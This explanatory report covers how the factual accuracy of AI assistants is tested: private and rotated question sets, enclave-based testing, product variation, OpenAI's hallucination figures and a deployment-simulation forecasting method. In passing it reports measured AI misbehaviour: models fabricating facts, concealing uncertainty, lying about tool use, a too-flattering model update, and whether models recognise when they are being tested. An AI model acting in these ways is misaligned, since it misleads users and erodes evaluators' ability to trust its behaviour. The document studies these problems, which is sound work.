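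Yang and colleagues use a language model to filter their biology questions, and three experts who reviewed 200 of them largely agreed with the model's ratings. The model rates whether a question is relevant, clear and about the main finding of its source paper, but it can't establish that the finding is true, and some new findings will turn out to be wrong.

Faulty questions also make it harder to compare versions when some batches have more of them than others. Suppose an assistant is right on 90% of sound questions, and the judge marks it wrong on every faulty one. If 2% of one batch and 5% of the next are faulty, its score falls from 88.2% to 85.5%. This drop is almost as large as the change in the earlier example, and a tester could easily mistake it for a decline in the assistant's accuracy.

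New questions are easy to generate, so most of the work is having people check them. In LiveNewsBench, people verify a subset of the questions, so testers can see whether the unverified ones give similar scores.

### Who can see the private questions?

Private questions arrive on the tested company's servers as plain text. Many companies offer settings that stop them from storing prompts, but *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) points out that the tester must still trust the company not to change its policy and everyone who handles the data not to make a mistake. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) warn in *Double Blind Evals* that private questions could accidentally end up in training data even with a contract and a no-storage policy.

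Many of these researchers work at Google, and they tried a technical solution with one of its models. A *secure enclave* is a computer whose hardware encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the company running it can't read the contents. The test works in four steps:

1. The tester and the model's owner each check a signed record of the software on the enclave.
2. The owner uploads the model and the tester uploads the questions, both in encrypted form.
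3. The enclave runs the test and sends out the overall results.
4. The enclave shuts down and erases its encryption keys.

The pilot ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private safety questions, including some from the industry group MLCommons. The tester didn't see the model's internal parameters, and Google didn't see the questions.

This still requires some trust, though much less than an ordinary API. The protection would fail if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer worked together to break it, and in the pilot Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model. The method is also a poor fit for deployed assistants. An isolated enclave can't search the live web, and if it releases only overall results, the tester can't have people audit the replies or compare two versions question by question.

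The public also has to trust whoever holds the questions. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, describe a conflict of interest at private companies that test models and do business with their developers. They argue that if such a company sells training data to a developer, its graders may favor the resulting model because it reflects their own preferences.

FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. According to *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), Epoch AI did not disclose that OpenAI had funded the set until after OpenAI had announced its score. Epoch AI later found errors in some of the questions in an internal review. Outsiders could hardly have found these errors, because most of the problems were hidden.

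Testers are nevertheless relying more on private questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave them more weight in its overall index in September to prevent gaming. A tester can make private questions easier to trust by disclosing who paid for the set and who has seen it, letting an independent auditor inspect it, and publishing the questions once it stops using them. Publishing a digital fingerprint of the set before the test would let anyone confirm later that the tester hadn't changed the questions after seeing the results.

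### A rotation schedule

A tester who wants both fresh questions and precise comparisons could keep 600 private probes in six groups of 100. Every three months, the oldest group leaves and a new one replaces it, so each probe normally serves for 18 months. Each quarter, the tester would:

1. Write a new group with the same mix of topics and types of answer as the one that is leaving, without selecting questions by how any assistant answers them.
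2. Have two people independently find the answer to each new question, and replace the question if they disagree.
3. Put all 600 probes to every assistant within a few days, and save each reply, each verdict and any pages the assistant opened.
4. Have the judge regrade 200 saved replies that people have already graded, to check whether the judge has changed.
5. Report the change on the probes that both tests share, with a separate score for the new group.
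6. Publish the retired group with its answers and results.

Consecutive tests share 500 probes, so the rise from 10% to 13% in the earlier example would still give a *z* of 3. Tests a year apart share only 200. With the same proportions, 8 answers would become wrong and 2 would become right, giving a *z* of 1.9. The tester could link more distant tests through the ones in between, but this would add error.

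The retirement rule should be fixed in advance, so that nobody can choose which questions to drop after seeing the scores. A probe would retire early in any of these cases:

- Its reference answer has become outdated, or turns out to be wrong or ambiguous.
- The question and its answer appear together on a public page that exists because of the test.
- An assistant opened such a page during a run.

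The tester would then remove the probe from both sides of any comparison and recalculate the change in score. A probe that every assistant answers correctly would stay until the tester retires its group. Dropping it early would lower every assistant's score, as happened with AA-Omniscience. The tester could still report a separate score for the hard questions.

Comparing scores on the new group of probes with scores on the old ones can also reveal contamination, but only if the effect is large. For an assistant that is right 80% of the time, the difference between its scores on 100 new probes and 500 old ones has a standard error of about 4.4 points. A gap of less than about nine points could easily be due to chance, so the tester would need to combine results from several quarters to detect a smaller effect.

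The schedule also has to account for developers who test many versions and announce the best result. Trask and colleagues cite a company that tried 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers, and published the top score. If developers have to name their final version before the new group of 100 questions is ready, they can't use scores on those questions to choose it.

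Writing and checking the probes is most of the work. Experts in the study by Islam and colleagues needed 24 minutes per question. At that rate, checking 100 new probes each quarter would take one person 40 hours, or two people working independently a total of 80 hours.

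## How are assistants tested while people are using them?

Even with a carefully rotated set of test questions, the results apply only to the system that answered them. A chat product can answer the same question differently depending on who asks, where they are and what day it is, so testers have to hold these conditions fixed or at least record them.

### What to fix and what to record

Developers often publish results from the API, but the comparison by Wang and colleagues showed that the app can give different answers. OpenAI warned in *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 launch announcement for that model, that ChatGPT may respond slightly differently because its system prompts and tools differ. A model's name may not identify the version either. According to a footnote, the GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary ChatGPT conversations isn't quite the same as the one in the API.

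Search is on by default in ChatGPT, while many API requests don't use it. A tester can turn search on or off but should also record whether the assistant searched, because it may answer from memory even when search is available.

Routing is harder to control. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to send each message either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons first. The choice depended partly on how complex the message looked, and adding "think hard about this" could change it. OpenAI kept retraining the router on users' behavior, so the same question could go to a different model a month later. Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller "mini" models answered instead. If a tester sent 500 probes from one account, weaker models might therefore have answered many of them.

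Such a fallback can also mix two models in one score. When OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on health questions, it used Claude Opus 5's answers wherever Fable's provider refused to answer. The combined score, 58.1%, appears under Fable's name.

Account settings can determine which models a user gets, whether the assistant remembers earlier chats, and which safety rules apply. In December 2025, for example, OpenAI was starting to roll out a system that estimates whether a user is under 18 and adds restrictions if so. New accounts with memory switched off are the easiest to compare, though they don't represent long-standing users.

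The tester should record the region because some questions have different right answers in different places. Income tax rates in Scotland, for instance, differ from those in England. The tester should also record the date, because both the facts and the product change. In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it too flattering, and rewrote the system prompt of the version that stayed in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked several kinds of unwanted behavior in ChatGPT and found that the rates often varied more from week to week within one release than between releases. Edits to the system prompt may explain some of this variation.

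### Asking one question several times

An assistant's answers also vary when none of these conditions change, as Full Fact's daily questions showed. Suppose an assistant always answers 400 of 500 probes correctly and has a 50% chance of answering each of the other 100 correctly. Its accuracy is 90%, but its score on a single run typically differs from that by about one point. Two runs can easily differ by two points, so a tester who ran the probes once before an update and once after might mistake chance variation for a change in the assistant. Averaging ten runs before the update and ten after reduces the typical difference due to chance from 1.4 points to less than half a point.

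Ten runs would also identify nearly all of the 100 unstable probes. The tester can then report how many probes the assistant always, sometimes and never gets right. Each run needs a fresh chat, or the assistant may repeat its earlier answer.

Repeating the same probes does less to improve an estimate of the assistant's accuracy on all questions of this kind. One run of 500 probes gives that estimate a standard error of 1.3 points. Ten runs of the same probes reduce it to 0.9, while asking 5,000 different questions once each would reduce it to 0.4.

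### Error rates on ordinary conversations

A developer can avoid guessing what people ask by using real conversations. For GPT-5, OpenAI took prompts representative of ChatGPT use, switched search on, and had its web-searching grader check the answers. These are OpenAI's results from August 2025:

| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
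| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 (its predecessor) | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o (its predecessor) | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

gpt-5-thinking made nearly as many correct claims per answer as o3 (last column), so it probably didn't make fewer mistakes just by saying less. The faster gpt-5-main made 13% fewer correct claims per answer than GPT-4o, so shorter answers may account for part of its improvement.

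ChatGPT's overall error rate depends on how the router split questions between the models, so none of these rows gives it. If gpt-5-main wrote 80% of the answers and gpt-5-thinking wrote the rest, about 10% of answers would contain a major error. With an even split, about 8% would. Both figures leave out the mini models and are accurate only if each model's error rate stays the same on the questions the router sends it.

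The improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking was larger on public test sets than on prompts from real use. Gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 on prompts from LongFact and FActScore, while its claim error rate on prompts from real use was about a third of o3's.

OpenAI repeated the test on production-like prompts in December 2025 for GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) puts the main results in charts, and Aigazine, an AI news site, gives these figures:

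| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking, as reported in August | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, as reported in December | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The first two rows are both for GPT-5, yet its claim error rate fell by three-quarters while the share of answers with a major error rose by half. OpenAI warns that it retests the latest versions of older models, so GPT-5 may have changed a little. But that alone is unlikely to have moved the two rates so far in opposite directions, so the prompts or the grading probably changed too. For example, the claim error rate would fall if the grader started splitting answers into more claims.

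The December figures compare the models on equal terms and show the claim error rate falling from 1.1% to 0.8%, so the results don't show that OpenAI cut the rate from 4.5% to 0.8% in four months. The measured improvement also depends on which model is the baseline. GPT-5.2 had major errors in 34% fewer answers than GPT-5.1, but only 21% fewer than GPT-5, because GPT-5.1 had been worse than GPT-5, which it replaced.

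In its launch announcement for GPT-5.2, OpenAI reported that answers with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1, but in the system card it described the model as on par with its predecessors or slightly better. The 30% figure comes from the highest reasoning setting with search on, which many users won't have had.

The card also reports that, with search on, GPT-5.2 had an error rate below 1% in each of five areas: business research, finance and tax, law, academic essays, and news.

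### Conversations that users flagged

In 2026, most of OpenAI's published hallucination results came from a different test, in which the new model answers conversations where users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up* reports that, in the March results, GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its answers were 18% less likely to contain any error. Claimer's *Public evidence library* reports that May's GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on flagged conversations, and 52.5% fewer on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance.

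The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* from September uses flagged conversations to measure whether the new answer contains any error and whether it repeats the error the user reported. According to OpenAI, Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at the fastest settings, which use the least reasoning. The card shows the results in a chart, but the text doesn't give the rates or the number of conversations.

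OpenAI warns that these error rates are probably much higher than those in ordinary use. The test measures whether a new model avoids mistakes that people caught an old one making. This helps developers fix known problems, but it can't show whether the product has become more accurate overall.

Suppose an old model gives wrong answers in 500 of 10,000 conversations, and users flag 50 of them. A new model corrects 60% of the old mistakes but makes 300 new ones in conversations that the old model got right. On the flagged conversations, errors fall from 50 to 20. Across all 10,000, the new model gives 200 + 300 = 500 wrong answers, as many as before.

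Flagged conversations also leave out the most convincing errors, because a user who asks about an unfamiliar subject may not notice a false answer. Most people who do notice probably don't report it, and some reports will be mistaken.

The selection may explain why GPT-5.4's two percentages differ. If an answer contains ten claims and errors are independent, cutting the claim error rate from 15% to 10% reduces it by a third, but the share of answers with an error falls only from 80% to 65%, or by 19%. At low error rates, both measures would fall by about a third. The published reductions, 33% for claims and 18% for answers, therefore suggest that most answers in the test still contained an error. This is only an inference, and the actual rates would be needed to confirm it.

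### Forecasting how a new model will behave

The most direct way to learn how a model behaves in use is to give it to some users and examine a random sample of its answers. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.2 before the full release and found that 1.6% of its answers were deceptive, which includes inventing facts or citations and sounding more confident in the answer than in the reasoning behind it. But in a live trial, users receive the bad answers before anyone counts them.

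OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to get an estimate earlier, called Deployment Simulation:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations and remove details that identify the user.
2. Keep each conversation up to one of the user's messages and delete the old model's reply.
3. Have the unreleased model write a new reply.
4. Have a judge look for unwanted behavior and calculate how often it occurs.
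5. After release, run the same judge on real conversations and compare the two rates.

OpenAI tested the simulation method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 and 20 kinds of behavior. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 7. When a rate changed by at least half between releases, the method correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's usual tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in 7 of the 13.

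A much simpler forecast did about as well overall. Williams and colleagues found that for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay where it had been for GPT-5.2. It did beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviors that changed most. Three categories that bear on honesty show how mixed the results were, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
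|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools, such as inventing a search result, would triple. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose by a fifth.

OpenAI registered its forecasts publicly. It revised them after GPT-5.4's release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. Williams and colleagues also disclose that the registered forecast listed GPT-5.2's fabrication rate as 74 instead of 267.7, an error that made their method look better than it was. Readers can judge the correction because the original forecast is on record.

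None of these rates measures factual accuracy. A reply counts as fabrication only if the model's private reasoning indicates that the statement isn't true, so honest mistakes don't count. This helps explain why the rate is about 0.3% of replies, while the same company's fact-checking grader had found major errors in several percent. A developer could replay the same conversations and have a fact-checking judge grade the replies instead. OpenAI says the method should work for any property of a model's replies.

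Search would make this harder, because the replay has to reproduce what the assistant would have found at the time, and the web keeps changing. If someone asked about a continuing news story in March, a replay in June might find June's news instead. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, rather than to changes in what people asked. For coding agents, they had another model imitate the tools' responses, using records of the original session. A model that tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones was then right only about half the time, no better than guessing.

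The sample is also selective. Williams and colleagues left out ChatGPT Enterprise customers, API users, and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, as well as temporary chats and conversations with attached files. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

An advantage of replayed conversations is that they don't look like a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a transcript came from an evaluation, it flagged 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests. Exam-style wording was one of the clues, so an assistant could probably recognize many factual test questions too. It wouldn't necessarily answer them differently. On the two sets of exam-style questions, the model's reasoning mentioned how it might be graded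 or monitored in less than 2% of cases.

OpenAI first tried the method in a published safety report with the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), and used it again for GPT-5.5. In both cards, OpenAI used the replays to estimate rates of prohibited content. The hallucination section of the GPT-5.5 card covers flagged conversations.

### Tests that outsiders can run

Outside testers can't see private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which were collected in 2023 and 2024 from users who agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. They were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which is too inaccurate to settle a close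 comparison. Outsiders can still use WildChat to give assistants from different companies the same realistic requests, and a fact-checking judge wouldn't need access to the models' private reasoning.

Another option is to test one subject thoroughly. CitizenQuery-UK, from Britain's Open Data Institute, tests models on government information. This subject suits outside testers because official guidance is public and can supply the reference answers. Wrong answers about a benefit or a deadline can also cost users money. A test on one subject can't estimate how often an assistant is wrong in general.

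### When the published number changes

The announcement of GPT-6 Astra lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scores 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%. Astra's score probably doesn't measure the same thing as GPT-5's similar 4.5%. The benchmark appears under "Alignment", and elsewhere in the announcement OpenAI reports that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to make false claims about its own abilities, which is close to the ratio of 12.2 to 4.2. If both results come from the same test, the 4.2% has little to do with false statements about the world.

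Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page for *Fortune* and found that the published rates had also changed. Astra's rate was 4.2% when the page first appeared, 2% a few hours later, and 4.2% again the next day. Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that it had made corrections to give the best estimate of each model's performance, and that most results vary by a few percentage points between runs. Variation of that size is as large as Astra's entire rate.

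Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details" about this benchmark and "doesn't even include the number of test items." Without that number, readers can't tell whether chance could explain the change. If the benchmark had 500 items, 4.2% would be 21 failures, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. With 5,000 items, the margin would be about 0.6 points, and chance would not explain a drop to 2%.

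Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at the data company Snorkel AI, was less suspicious. He told Forlini that the model, its settings and the grading often keep changing until the last days before a launch. He would like companies to explain what changed whenever they revise a score. OpenAI already does some of this. In a dated log in its system card, it reported that it corrected Astra's health scores on September 22 because the earlier tests had used a wrong setting.

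### What a published accuracy figure must state

A reader can check an accuracy figure only if the tester reports:

- **The system:** app or API, model version, subscription plan, reasoning setting, search, memory, region and test dates. If the product uses several models, the tester should also give each one's share of the answers, if known.
- **The questions:** where they came from, how many there were, which users or subjects are missing, and whether anyone selected them because an earlier model had failed.
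- **The runs:** how many times the assistant answered each question, and whether the score is an average or the best result.
- **The unit:** claims or whole answers, what counts as a major error, and how the score treats abstentions and claims the judge couldn't verify.
- **The judge:** its model and instructions, and its sensitivity and specificity on a human-graded sample of these answers.
- **The result:** the actual error rate with a margin of error, as well as any percentage improvement.
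- **The comparison:** older models' scores on the same questions, with the same judge and settings.
- **Revisions:** what changed, when and why.

The health results in the Astra card come closer to this standard than the hallucination results. Because longer answers can earn more points, OpenAI reports each model's score on one test with and without a correction for length, along with the average answer length. Astra scores 64.7 with the correction and 68.2 without it, and its answers average 3,185 characters. OpenAI also publishes the size of the correction, so a reader can recalculate the adjusted score.

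A developer can't publish its users' private conversations, so outsiders can't fully repeat a test based on them. The developer could also run the same judge, with the same settings, on a public set of conversations such as WildChat, and release the assistant's replies and the judge's verdicts. Outsiders could then check the grading, but they would still have to trust the developer's account of how it sampled the private conversations.
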